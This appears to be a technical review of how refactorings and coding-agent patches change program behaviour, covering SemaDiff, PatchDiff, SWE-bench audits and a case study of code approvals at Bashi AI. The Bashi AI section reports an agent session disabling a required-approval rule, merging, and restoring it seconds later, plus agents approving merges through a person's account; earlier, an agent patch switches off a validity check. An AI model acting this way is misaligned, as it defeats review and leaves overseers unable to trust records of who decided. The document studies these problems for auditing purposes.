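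## A refactoring of getTokenList that changed behaviour

The name of a refactoring describes the form of an edit and doesn't guarantee that the program behaves as before. *A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis* (2018) distinguishes pure refactoring from impure refactoring, which mixes restructuring with other modifications and may alter behaviour. Developers can also alter behaviour by accident in edits they intend only as tidying.

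Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *SemaDiff*, discuss such an edit from an Apache project. The class `StringTokenizer` in Apache Commons Text, a Java library, splits text into pieces known as tokens. Its method `getTokenList` used to copy the tokens into a new list, called `copy` here:

```java
public List<String> getTokenList() {
    checkTokenized();
    final List<String> copy = new ArrayList<>(tokens.length);
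    Collections.addAll(copy, tokens);
    return copy;
}
```

A developer replaced the last three statements with one:

```java
public List<String> getTokenList() {
    checkTokenized();
    return Arrays.asList(tokens);
}
```

Both versions return the same tokens in the same order, but a caller can't add to the list returned by the second version, and replacing an item in that list also changes the tokenizer.

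### What the edit script shows

If GumTree pairs the two return statements, the script contains the following actions. Most rows stand for several actions, one for each node.

| Action | Code |
|---|---|
| Delete | The declaration of `copy`, including `new ArrayList<>(tokens.length)` |
| Delete | The statement `Collections.addAll(copy, tokens)` |
| Delete | The name `copy` in the return statement |
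| Insert | A method call in the return statement, with the names `Arrays`, `asList` and `tokens` |

Another matching could produce a script that keeps the call to `addAll`, moves it into the return statement and updates its names to `Arrays` and `asList`. Both scripts contain the whole change and describe it reasonably well.

Ayub and colleagues describe the edit as inlining a variable, which means replacing the variable with the expression assigned to it. Mechanical inlining would have produced `return new ArrayList<>(tokens.length)`, which returns an empty list, because the old code filled the list in a separate statement. The developer also switched to a different library method, and that switch changed the behaviour.

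The script shows that the method now calls `Arrays.asList` instead of creating an `ArrayList`. A reader has to know what `asList` does to judge whether this matters, but the tree contains only its name.

### What `Arrays.asList` returns

According to OpenJDK's *Arrays.asList methods needs better documentation*, a 2018 revision of Java's documentation, `asList` returns a fixed-size list that uses the original array as its storage. Any method that would change the list's size throws an `UnsupportedOperationException`. Items can still be replaced, which also changes the array.

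In `StringTokenizer`, that array is the tokenizer's own working copy of the tokens. Suppose a program runs these two lines:

```java
StringTokenizer t = new StringTokenizer("a b c", " ");
List<String> list = t.getTokenList();
```

What happens next depends on how the program uses the list. Each row starts from a fresh tokenizer:

| What the program does | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
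| Reads the first item | "a" | "a" |
| Adds "d" | The list has four items | The program throws an exception |
| Removes the first item | The list has two items | The program throws an exception |
| Replaces the first item with "x", then calls `t.next()` | "a" | "x" |

The last case is probably the hardest to notice, since no error occurs. `next()` reads from the shared array, so it returns a token that was never in the text. The wrong token stays in the array until someone calls `reset()`, which makes the tokenizer split its text again.

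The compiler can't warn about this because both versions return a `List<String>`, and Java's `List` type allows lists that refuse additions. Printing the name of the list's class might not help either. OpenJDK's *JDK 7033681*, the user complaint behind the new documentation, points out that `asList` returns an object of a class named `ArrayList` that isn't the usual `java.util.ArrayList`, and that the old documentation didn't mention that `add` and `remove` don't work. According to the 2018 revision, many programmers make the opposite mistake and assume the list can't be modified at all.

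The comment above `getTokenList` in the library's current code describes the returned list as an "independent modifiable list". A reviewer who compared that comment with the documentation of `asList` would see the conflict, but an edit script for the method would include neither text because the developer didn't change them.

Apache Commons list the repair in version 1.11.0 of the library, released in October 2023. The Apache Commons source code now copies the tokens again:

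```java
return new ArrayList<>(Arrays.asList(tokens));
```

Here `asList` is safe because the new `ArrayList` has its own storage. The repaired method behaves like the original, but its tree is much closer to the faulty version's than to the original's. A tool that compared behaviour by tree distance would wrongly rate the repaired method as behaving more like the faulty version.

### Checking refactorings against rules

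PurityChecker, an extension of RefactoringMiner, tries to separate pure refactorings from impure ones without running any code. According to *SWE-Refactor* (2026), it first identifies the refactorings in a commit, then checks whether the changes to each original statement follow predefined rules for that type of refactoring. For example, a rule for Extract Method might let a parameter replace a local variable but not let `>` replace `>=`.

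*SWE-Refactor*, which used PurityChecker to collect clean examples for a benchmark, reports that the tool has an average precision of 95% and a recall of 88%. Those figures are for individual refactorings within methods. An auditor can't apply them to whole commits, because a commit can contain both a pure refactoring and an unrelated bug fix. PurityChecker also handles only nine types of refactoring. Inlining a variable happens inside a method, so the `getTokenList` change is probably outside its scope.

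Researchers who need a set of pure refactorings still read the code themselves. *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026) required commits to compile before and after the change, leave the tests unchanged and modify code that the tests exercise. After these automatic checks, the researchers inspected the remaining commits by hand and removed another 62 that weren't pure refactorings.

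### How SemaDiff tests a commit

SemaDiff looks for behaviour changes with differential testing, which runs the same tests on two versions of a program and compares the results. PatchDiff applies the same idea to agents' bug fixes.

Refactoring makes this harder than it sounds. If a commit renames `getTokenList`, a test that calls the old name won't compile against the new version. SemaDiff therefore tests code that calls the changed code, provided that the calling code is the same in both versions. It works in three steps:

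1. **Find the changed code and its callers.** SemaDiff lists the files that the commit modified, parses both versions and works out which classes call the modified code. It discards any caller that the commit also changed.
2. **Generate another caller.** It gives GPT-5 the diff and the name of the changed class, and asks for a new class that uses the changed code through public methods and compiles against both versions. If the class doesn't compile, SemaDiff asks again.
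3. **Generate and run tests.** It gives GPT-5 the diff and the calling classes, and asks for tests that should reveal any change in behaviour. If the tests don't compile, the model gets up to three attempts to repair them. SemaDiff then runs the tests on both versions and classifies the commit as behaviour-changing if any result differs.

For `getTokenList`, a generated caller could be as short as this:

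```java
public class TokenListCaller {
    public int sizeAfterAdding(String text) {
        List<String> list = new StringTokenizer(text, " ").getTokenList();
        list.add("d");
        return list.size();
    }
}
```

A test that checks whether `sizeAfterAdding("a b c")` returns 4 passes on the old version and fails with an exception on the new one. A test that only reads the list would pass on both.

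The paper shows a class generated for a commit that renamed the private method `defensiveCopy` to `clone`. No outside class can call a private method, so the generated class calls a public method that uses it. It passes in an array of configurations, alters the array afterwards, and checks which configuration comes back. This check would expose a version that had stopped copying the array, which is the same kind of mistake as in `getTokenList`. The commit only renamed the method, so both versions should give the same result.

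Tests of the generated calling classes exposed about 98% of the behaviour changes that SemaDiff found, compared with about 15% for tests of the projects' own classes. In about half of the cases, no code in the project called the changed code, which is normal for a library. Existing callers can also be hard to run. For example, one method in the network library Commons Net has a caller that reaches it only during a live session with a mail server, whereas the generated class calls it directly.

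### The labelled commits

Ayub and colleagues tested SemaDiff on 183 commits from seven open-source Java projects, five of them from the Apache Commons family. They excluded commits whose messages mentioned bug fixes, and kept those that compiled and had at least one refactoring detected by RefactoringMiner. Commons Text isn't among the seven projects, so the results don't include the `getTokenList` commit.

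Three of the researchers independently labelled every commit as preserving or changing behaviour. They then met to discuss 41 ambiguous cases and wrote tests to settle some of them. Each researcher's first labels matched the final ones for 88% to 92% of commits, so even specialists who read the whole change mislabelled roughly one commit in ten, judged by the final labels.

That standard is strict in that the team labelled any added functionality as a behaviour change, even a private method becoming public. Fifteen of the 41 commits they discussed added functionality without affecting the program's existing logic. Many of these wouldn't count under the definition of a behaviour-altering edit as one that gives a different result for some input. SemaDiff can hardly detect them either, because a class that calls the newly public method doesn't compile against the old version.

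### Results, with the counts corrected

Ayub and colleagues compared SemaDiff with PurityChecker and with three language models that only read the diff. These are the published results in percent, where precision and recall refer to finding behaviour changes:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemaDiff | 75.95 | 100 | 58.89 | 3.82 |
| GPT-5 reading the diff | 86.89 | 84.47 | 91.58 | 0 |
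| DeepSeek reading the diff | 83.61 | 82.83 | 86.32 | 0 |
| Llama reading the diff | 78.14 | 81.11 | 76.84 | 0 |
| PurityChecker | 20.77 | 66.67 | 76.19 | 65.03 |

The paper calls the third model CodeLlama in its tables, but its description of the experiment names Llama 3.3.

One passage in the paper counts 95 commits that preserve behaviour and 88 that change it, but the table of projects reverses these numbers. The table must be right, because GPT-5's recall of 91.58% matches 87 out of 95, and no whole number out of 88 gives that percentage.

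SemaDiff's published recall of 58.89% is also too high if it is meant to cover all 95 changing commits. SemaDiff found 53 of them, which is 55.8%, whereas 58.89% is 53 out of 90. It failed to produce a result for seven commits, and the accuracy figure implies that five of these were changing commits, so the recall apparently leaves them out.

With these corrections, the percentages can be turned back into numbers of commits:

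| Method | Changes found, of 95 | False alarms, of 88 | Wrong "preserving" verdicts | Commits without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemaDiff | 53 | 0 | 37 of 123 (30%) | 7 |
| GPT-5 reading the diff | 87 | 16 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek reading the diff | 82 | 17 | 13 of 84 (15%) | 0 |
| Llama reading the diff | 73 | 17 | 22 of about 93 (24%) | 0 |
| PurityChecker | 32 | 16 | 10 of 16 (63%) | 119 |

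The paper describes PurityChecker as highly accurate within its scope, but the tool was right on only 38 of the 64 commits it judged (59%). The research team includes Nikolaos Tsantalis, one of RefactoringMiner's developers, so this isn't criticism from a rival group. PurityChecker may have scored low partly because it judges refactorings, while the labels apply to whole commits.

SemaDiff's perfect precision follows largely from its method. If a test gives different results on the two versions, their behaviour differs for that test's input. A false alarm would require something like a test whose result varies between runs of the same code. Precision also stayed at 100% when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with either of the other models, or with Randoop, an older tool that generates tests without a language model. Even so, 53 correct verdicts in a row are compatible with a true error rate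 of up to about 5%.

The choice of test generator had a large effect on recall. With Llama, SemaDiff's recall fell to 19.67%, mainly because the generated classes often didn't compile. The Randoop version produced no result for 45% of the commits, and its recall was 37.9%. (The paper gives its accuracy as 34.9% in one place and about 22% in another.)

GPT-5 flagged 87 of the changing commits from the diff alone, but SemaDiff's tests, written by the same model, missed at least 34 of these. Added functionality may explain some of the misses. If SemaDiff missed all fifteen of the commits discussed above, it found 53 of the other 80, or 66%. The instructions to the model probably contributed too. They limit it to the tests it is most confident in, and to passing tests if the change is a pure refactoring. A behaviour change that GPT-5 mistakes for a pure refactoring therefore gets no test designed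 to expose it.

### Which mistakes cost an auditor more

A false alarm makes an auditor read one commit unnecessarily. A missed change is usually worse, because the auditor may never look again at a commit that a tool has marked as harmless. GPT-5's reading of the diff was therefore more useful than SemaDiff, despite its lower precision. An auditor who read every commit that GPT-5 flagged would read 103 commits and miss 8 behaviour changes. With SemaDiff, the auditor would read 60, including the seven without a verdict, and miss 37.

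The trade-off depends on how common behaviour changes are. They make up more than half of the commits in this dataset, partly because the researchers deliberately included commits that mix refactoring with other changes. If an agent submitted 1,000 refactoring commits and 50 of them altered behaviour, then at the study's rates GPT-5 would find about 46 of the 50 but would also flag about 173 harmless commits, so nearly four in five of its warnings would be false. SemaDiff would find about 28 with hardly any false alarms. A reviewer who gets mostly false warnings may stop reading them carefully, which would make GPT-5's higher recall less useful.

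The two methods also leave different kinds of evidence. A language model can use information about `Arrays.asList` that isn't in the tree, but its verdict is unproven and may change on a second run. SemaDiff produces a test that anyone can run again on both versions. For an audit trail, it would make sense to have a model read every diff, try to confirm each warning with a test, and send the unconfirmed warnings to a person. Ayub and colleagues didn't test this combination. They used GPT-5, released in August 2025, and newer models would probably do better at both tasks.

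A "preserving" verdict from SemaDiff should be recorded as "no difference found", because it means only that a limited set of tests gave the same results. In this study, the verdict was wrong for 30% of the commits that received it.

### Proving that two versions agree

To show that behaviour hasn't changed, a tool has to analyse all inputs at once. Tools attempt this with three well-known approaches, whose guarantees differ in strength.

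Semantic Diff, a tool Daniel Jackson and David Ladd published in 1994, compares two versions of a procedure by working out which inputs each output depends on. If `total = price + fee` becomes `total = price`, the tool reports that `total` no longer depends on `fee`. Renaming a local variable doesn't change the report, because each output still depends on the same inputs.

The analysis is quick but approximate. Changing `price + fee` to `price - fee` doesn't change the dependences, so the tool misses the change. Adding `weight * 0` to the total creates an apparent dependence on `weight`, although no result changes. The report helps a reader understand an edit, but it doesn't prove whether two versions behave the same.

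**SymDiff.** Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft Research presented SymDiff in 2012. It translates two versions of a procedure into logical formulas and asks an automatic solver whether any input makes their outputs differ. For the change in the discount function from 0.9 to 0.8, the question is:

```
Is there a price for which 0.9 × price ≠ 0.8 × price?
```

The solver can find a price at which the two versions differ, such as 1. For the version that only removed a variable, both sides are `0.9 × price`, so the solver proves that no such price exists and that the two versions agree for every price.

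SymDiff checks one pair of procedures at a time. When a procedure calls another that SymDiff has already shown to be equivalent in both versions, it treats the call as an unknown function that always gives the same result for the same arguments. This keeps the formulas small, but the solver may report a difference that can't occur in the real program, because the formulas contain no other information about the function. To handle loops, the user can have SymDiff check a fixed number of iterations, which leaves longer runs unproved, or turn each loop into a recursive procedure.

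**Regression verification.** Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed a method in the late 2000s for programs with loops and recursion. Here are two versions of a C function that adds the numbers from 1 to `n`:

```c
// Old
int sum(int n) { if (n <= 0) return 0; return n + sum(n - 1); }

// New
int sum(int n) { if (n < 1) return 0; return sum(n - 1) + n; }
```

The proof takes three steps:

1. Assume that the inner calls to `sum` agree, and replace both with the same unknown function `U`.
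2. Compare what is left. For whole numbers, `n <= 0` and `n < 1` mean the same thing, and `n + U(n - 1)` equals `U(n - 1) + n`. The two bodies therefore agree for every `n`.
3. Conclude that the two functions agree. A call that stops makes only finitely many inner calls. The innermost versions agree without relying on the assumption, so the calls that use them agree too, and so on up to the first call.

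This proves partial equivalence, meaning the two versions give the same result for every input on which both stop. One version could still run forever on an input where the other stops, though Godlin and Strichman have a separate rule for proving that both stop on the same inputs. The method can also fail to prove that equivalent versions are equivalent, as Turing's result implies it must for some programs. For example, if a developer rewrote `sum` to count upwards from 1, the inner calls would no longer correspond and the proof would fail.

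### Why proofs rarely cover a whole project

Libraries are one obstacle. A prover that treats `Arrays.asList` and the `ArrayList` constructor as unknown functions would correctly fail to prove the faulty `getTokenList` equivalent to the original. But it would also fail for the repaired version, because it can't establish that copying through `asList` gives the same result as `addAll`. An auditor would get the same warning for the fault and for its repair.

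To separate the two, someone has to specify for the prover what each library method does, including which array each list uses for storage. A typical Java project relies on many such methods, and on files, databases and network services whose behaviour is harder to specify.

The prover also needs a definition of equal results. Java's `equals` method returns `true` for two lists that contain the same items in the same order, so it returns `true` for the old and new results of `getTokenList`. A proof based on this definition would certify the faulty edit as harmless. The definition has to include what callers can do with the list afterwards.

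The number of possible paths is also a problem, since a function with 30 independent `if` statements has over a billion. Solvers don't check each path separately, but they can still run out of time on ordinary code. These methods also start by pairing old procedures with new ones, and refactorings that split, merge or move functions break that pairing.

Regression verification has an advantage for large projects because it needs to examine only the functions that changed and those that depend on them. It is most practical for small calculations with few library calls, such as a price formula or an eligibility check. Most of an agent's pull requests are meant to change behaviour, so a proof of equivalence is useful mainly when the agent describes its edit as a refactoring.

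## Agent patches on SWE-bench that behave differently from the human fix

A bug fix should change the program's behaviour, so comparing the code before and after an agent's commit shows a difference whether the patch is good or bad. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) instead compares agents' patches with the project developers' fixes for the same issues.

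SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, a system gets the description of a real issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch that passes the developers' tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose after hiring 93 developers to screen out tasks with unsuitable tests.

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches from three agent systems of early 2025. CodeStory had passed 311 of the 500 tasks, Learn-by-interact 301 and OpenHands 265.

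Some of these patches passed only because the benchmark runs just the test files that the human fix changed. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. This count excludes failures over coding conventions alone, such as stray spaces at the end of a line.

### How PatchDiff looks for differences

A project's own tests don't cover everything either, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that writes new tests to separate an agent's patch from the human fix. It works in four steps:

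1. **Discard identical patches.** PatchDiff skips any patch that matches the human fix apart from comments.
2. **Choose functions to test.** It runs the developers' tests on both versions and records each chain of calls that leads from a test to a function that either patch modified. The first function in the chain that isn't part of a test becomes a target. PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains.
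3. **Write the tests.** For each target, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the surrounding code and example call chains. It asks for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other, and gives the model two chances to repair tests that don't work.
4. **Filter the tests.** It drops tests that enter the project through other functions. It then runs the rest 20 times on each version and keeps those that pass every time on one and fail at least once on the other.

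The last filter is fairly weak against tests that fail at random. A test that fails in one run out of twenty, regardless of the patch, would get through it about 46% of the time.

PatchDiff still did much better than two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp. On the 133 patches with a compatible version of Python, PatchDiff found a difference for 56, while the other two found none. Those two often failed to produce any tests.

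### A check that the agent switched off

One of the patches was for sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Sympy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but a user can switch this off with `evaluate(False)`. The issue reported that with evaluation off, creating the ordinary point (1, 2) failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The error came from a check that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

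```python
if any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

CodeStory put the check inside a new condition:

```python
if evaluate:
    if any(im(c) for c in coords):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The old `if` statement appears unchanged in the new file, so GumTree can match it as a whole. The edit script then has three actions:

| Action | Node | New position |
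|---|---|---|
| Insert | An `if` statement | Where the old check was |
| Insert | The name `evaluate` | The condition of the new `if` |
| Move | The old `if` statement, with everything beneath it | The body of the new `if` |

(A parser that gives each indented block its own node would add a fourth action.)

The script is complete and accurate, and it is clearer than a line diff, which couldn't show the move. The script shows that the check now runs only when evaluation is on, which seems like a sensible fix for a complaint that the check misfires when evaluation is off.

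To see the problem, the reader has to know what `im` returns. It gives the imaginary part of a number, so `im(1)` is normally 0, which Python treats as false, and the check raises no error. With evaluation off, `im` returns something that Python treats as true for every input, so the check rejected real and imaginary coordinates alike. The check was still needed, but it was misreading the result of `im`. The developers corrected that:

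```python
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The two patches agree on the case in the issue but not on points that really are invalid. In this table, `I` is the imaginary unit:

| Point | Evaluation | Before | Agent's patch | Human fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | On | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| (`I`, 1) | On | Error | Error | Error |
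| (1, 2) | Off | Error (the bug) | Accepted | Accepted |
| (`I`, 1) | Off | Error | Accepted | Error |

PatchDiff found the difference in the last row using a test that creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)` and expects an error. The test passes with the human fix and fails with the agent's patch.

The script for the human fix is longer, with five actions. It inserts a comparison, the attribute `is_zero`, the operator `is` and the value `False`, and moves `im(c)` beneath them. Neither script contains the definition of `im`, because neither patch changed it.

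### How many patches were wrong

PatchDiff found a difference from the human fix in 260 of the 877 passing patches. The researchers then judged a sample of 77 of these by hand against the issue, the tests and the human fix.

| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the project's full tests | 68 of 877 | 7.8% |
| Behaved differently from the human fix | 260 of 877 | 29.6% |
| Sampled divergent patches that were certainly wrong | 22 of 77 | 28.6% |
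| Sampled divergent patches that were certainly correct | 4 of 77 | 5.2% |
| Sampled divergent patches that the researchers couldn't settle | 51 of 77 | 66.2% |

The 28.6% applies only to patches that PatchDiff had already flagged. To estimate the share of all passing patches that are wrong, the researchers scaled the sample up:

1. If 22 of 77 divergent patches are wrong, about 74 of the 260 are.
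2. Another 23 patches failed the full tests without PatchDiff flagging them, for a total of about 97.
3. That is roughly 11% of the 877 passing patches.

The paper reports that this inflates the systems' scores by 6.2 percentage points in the abstract, but 6.4 in the introduction and results. The 6.2 is probably a mistake, because the three systems solved 58.5% of tasks on average and 11.0% of that is 6.4 points, while dividing 97 by the 1,500 attempts gives 6.5. The sampling error matters more than this discrepancy. Given the study's margin of 9.4 points on the sample, the inflation could be anywhere from about 5 to 8 points, and some of the unsettled patches may also be wrong.

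The researchers also sorted the 77 patches by the change that caused the difference:

| How the agent's patch differed | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It made a similar change but implemented it differently | 36 | 46.8% |
| It changed behaviour that the human fix left alone | 21 | 27.3% |
| It had no behavioural change in common with the human fix | 16 | 20.8% |
| It lacked a change that the human fix made | 4 | 5.2% |

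Extra changes were about five times as common as missing ones. Thirteen of the 21 patches with extra changes handled additional situations, such as special inputs, and the other eight altered existing logic. Extra changes caused the errors in eight of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong. So 38% of the patches with extra changes were certainly wrong, compared with 25% of the rest, but the sample is too small to show that extra changes are riskier.

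Some extra changes are easy to see in an edit script. One patch for Django, a web framework, fixed the reported bug but also repeated a nearby line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. The script for this patch would include an inserted statement identical to an existing one, which a reader could question without knowing Django.

### Differences that aren't errors

Most of the 51 unsettled patches differed from the human fix in behaviour that the issue didn't specify. One issue in the plotting library matplotlib was a request to make figures saveable in a Python format called pickle. CodeStory's patch left a reloaded figure without its drawing surface, whereas the human fix kept the surface available. The issue doesn't specify what should happen on reloading, so Wang and colleagues couldn't call the patch wrong.

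Sometimes the agent's version is better. Sympy can turn a mathematical expression into Python code, and one issue reported that it left out the comma in a tuple with a single item, which Python writes as `(1,)`. The developers' fix adds a comma to every tuple, and Learn-by-interact's adds one only when there is exactly one item:

| Items | Agent's patch | Human fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(1,)` | `(1,)` |
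| 1 and 2 | `(1, 2)` | `(1, 2,)` |
| None | `()` | `(,)` |

The two forms in the second row mean the same thing in Python, but `(,)` isn't valid code. So a test on the empty tuple would flag the agent's patch for differing from a faulty human fix.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how studies decide that a patch is correct, recommends recording whether a patch differs from the human fix separately from whether it is judged wrong. In a later review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warned that tests from a pull request can also be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change.

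The larger limitation for an auditor is that PatchDiff measures differences in behaviour between two fixes, so the 29.6% doesn't measure how often agents changed the program's behaviour. Practically every successful bug fix changes it. In ordinary work, there is also no human fix to compare with the agent's.

### Measurements on newer agents

Agents have improved a lot since early 2025, but their passing patches still often differ from the human ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then reran 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

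In one Django task, the developers converted a database password to text with `str(passwd)` before passing it to another program. Twenty-five agent patches passed the password without converting it, which fails if the password is a number. An edit script would list the new assignment but would not show that the call to `str` was missing.

In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models compare passing patches with the human fixes. Both models reported a functional difference in 57% of the patches, and the share was higher for more recently released models. The judges read the code but ran no tests, so some of these differences may not be real.

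The most detailed measurement covers 18 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split 6,728 passing patches into blocks of changed lines. They undid one block at a time, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded.

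That doesn't make all of these blocks excessive, because the tests may not cover what a block does. The researchers therefore had a language model write short programs that call the changed code, and ran them on the agent's patch with and without the block, and on the human fix. They did this for 3,559 unneeded blocks:

| Result | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The human fix behaved like the patch with the block | 1,263 | 35.5% |
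| The human fix behaved like the patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| The results were mixed, or the human fix matched neither | 302 | 8.5% |
| Undoing the block made no visible difference | 408 | 11.5% |

89% of the blocks changed behaviour, but over a third of them did something the developers had also done. The second row is the closest thing here to a count of unrequested changes.

Whether agents over-edit more than people depends on the measure. Judged by the benchmark's tests alone, 88.7% of the code blocks in the agents' patches were needed, compared with 86.4% in the developers'. If a block also counts as needed when the human fix makes the same change in behaviour, the figures rise to 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers. This measure favours the developers because it compares their patches with themselves.

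On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages, about 20% of the agents' code blocks were not needed to pass the tests, and the share was similar for the developers' code. Models that solved more of these tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. A model that has memorized the human fix will probably write a patch closer to it, so newer agents may diverge from human fixes more on unfamiliar code than these studies suggest.

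### Whether an edit script could flag patches that change too much

The simplest approach would be to flag long edit scripts. Researchers have tried related ideas on older repair tools. *S3* rejects a patch if it differs too much from the buggy code, and *ODS* trains a classifier on 202 features of the syntax tree, according to *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2026).

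For recent agents, the size of a block of lines in a patch is a poor guide to whether the block lies outside every function that the human fix touched. Goel and colleagues scored methods of identifying such blocks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Block size scored 0.478, while undoing the block and rerunning the tests scored 0.718. They measured size in lines, so a count of tree edits might do slightly better. They had planned to divide the patches into statements with GumTree, but chose blocks of lines because these work in any language and are easy to undo exactly.

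Neither method would catch the sympy patch. Its edit script is shorter than the human fix's, and undoing its only block brings back the reported bug, so the block counts as needed. The patch also changes the same few lines as the human fix, so a search for edits in unexpected places would miss it.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) similarly points out that a short patch can still add branches or nesting that make code harder to review, so it also measures how much cognitive complexity a patch adds, using the syntax tree. The agent's sympy patch would score higher on this measure than the human fix because it puts one `if` inside another, but many correct patches also add an `if`.

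Comparing the structure of an agent's patch with that of a human fix wouldn't work well either, even where a human fix exists. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that 43% to 68% of agents' patches, depending on the agent, differed structurally from the developers' fixes. Many of these patches were successful, so a tool that flagged them all would raise many false alarms.

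A narrower rule may be more useful, such as having a reviewing tool ask a person to look at every case in which an agent has made an existing check conditional. In the sympy script, an existing statement that raises an error moves under a new condition, and GumTree's move action makes this pattern easy to search for. The rule would catch this patch, but it would also flag sensible conditions, and none of these studies tested it.

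The script could also serve as a checklist, with the agent giving a reason for each group of edits. Goel and colleagues tried something similar, asking 17 of the models to justify every block in their final diff and drop any they couldn't. The researchers also considered about 66% of the dropped code blocks unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all the blocks the researchers considered unneeded. A person would still have to read the reasons for the edits the agent kept.

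If there is no human fix, an auditor could have a second agent solve the same issue and compare the two patches with PatchDiff. If the patches behave differently on some input, either the request was unclear about that input or one of the agents was wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because agents can make the same mistake, as in the 25 patches without `str`.

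## Who changed and who approved the code at Bashi AI

An edit script doesn't record who made a change, why they made it, or who approved it. Most companies get the author and the approver from the platform that hosts their code, such as GitHub, which links every approval to an account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes what happened to those records at Bashi AI, a London startup, when coding agents began to work through people's accounts.

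### Seventy-one approvals by an agent

Bashi AI builds software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a business protects customer data, and had to show how each change reached the product. Adam Manji, the technical lead, and two engineers relied on a GitHub rule that blocked a pull request from entering the main branch unless an account other than the author's had approved its latest version and the required automated checks had passed.

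Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. The sessions used Manji's GitHub account to open pull requests and to approve and merge the engineers' work. No agent had its own account.

From 3 October 2026 until the study ended on 16 October, the company merged 263 pull requests into main, not counting those from a bot that updates dependencies. All 263 met the rule:

| Whose account gave the only valid approval | Whose account opened the pull request | Merges |
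|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's | An engineer's | 71 |

An agent session submitted the approval for each of the 71 merges in the last row (27% of the total). In 57 of them, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. On GitHub, each merge looks like one colleague approving another's work.

The other 192 merges aren't proven to be human decisions either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the diff and draft the review, while the engineer checks their findings and decides whether to approve. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines to compare with this account.

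### Why the records can't show who decided

GitHub records which account gave an approval, which version it applied to and when. Manji could add the saved transcripts of the agent sessions, which contain the commands that submitted the approvals. Most of these commands ran a script that approved a pull request if all its checks had passed.

The transcripts still don't show who made each decision. Manji made some personally and told a session to pass them on, but left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically. Both arrangements produce the same command and the same entry on GitHub, and Manji kept no note of which was which. The 71 approvals therefore don't prove that no person looked at the code, and the records can't establish whether someone did.

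Claude Code deletes even the transcripts after about 30 days, so for merges before 14 September, Manji could no longer check which commands a session had issued.

GitHub's record also omits any conditions attached to an approval. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged through Manji's account without the fix.

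The same account could also change the approval rule. On 29 September, a script run by an agent session set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. GitHub showed the company only its current settings, so an auditor checking them afterwards would have seen nothing unusual. Manji learned of the change from the transcripts.

To find merges that had escaped the rule, Manji recomputed it from GitHub's stored data:

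1. Look for an approval of the exact version that merged. It must come from an account other than the author's, predate the merge and still be in force.
2. Find the latest run of the required check on that version that started before the merge.
3. Accept the merge if that run succeeded and finished before the merge.

The test confirmed all 263 merges into main. It also found 18 failures among the 59 merges of the previous five days, when agents were still switching enforcement off, and six more failures on working branches that the rule didn't cover. An auditor can repeat the test at any time, but it checks only accounts, versions and times.

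Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of named people, and letting only people change the settings. Bashi AI hadn't yet done any of this three days after the study ended. The paper covers one small company, and Manji directed the agents and manages the engineers who answered the questions. But the problem comes from shared accounts, so it should arise wherever agents use people's logins.

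Author names in Git have the same weakness. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models generated all 2,778 commits. Git credited 2,314 of them (83.3%) to human accounts, partly because early sessions used the default Git settings on the developers' machines. Only 324 of those 2,314 commits also named an agent as co-author. Developers can turn such markers off, so neither a human account nor a missing marker shows that someone wrote the code without AI, as *Agent or Human?* (2026) points out.

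### What Git AI and agentdiff add

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records authorship while the agent works:

1. After an agent edits a file or runs a command, a hook in the agent's software calls Git AI. A hook is a short program that runs automatically at a set moment. Git AI compares the files with their last saved state and marks the new lines as the agent's.
2. When someone commits the code, Git AI attaches a note that lists which session wrote which lines. The note includes the agent, the model and a link to the conversation.
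3. If someone later combines or reorders commits, Git AI copies the notes to the new ones.

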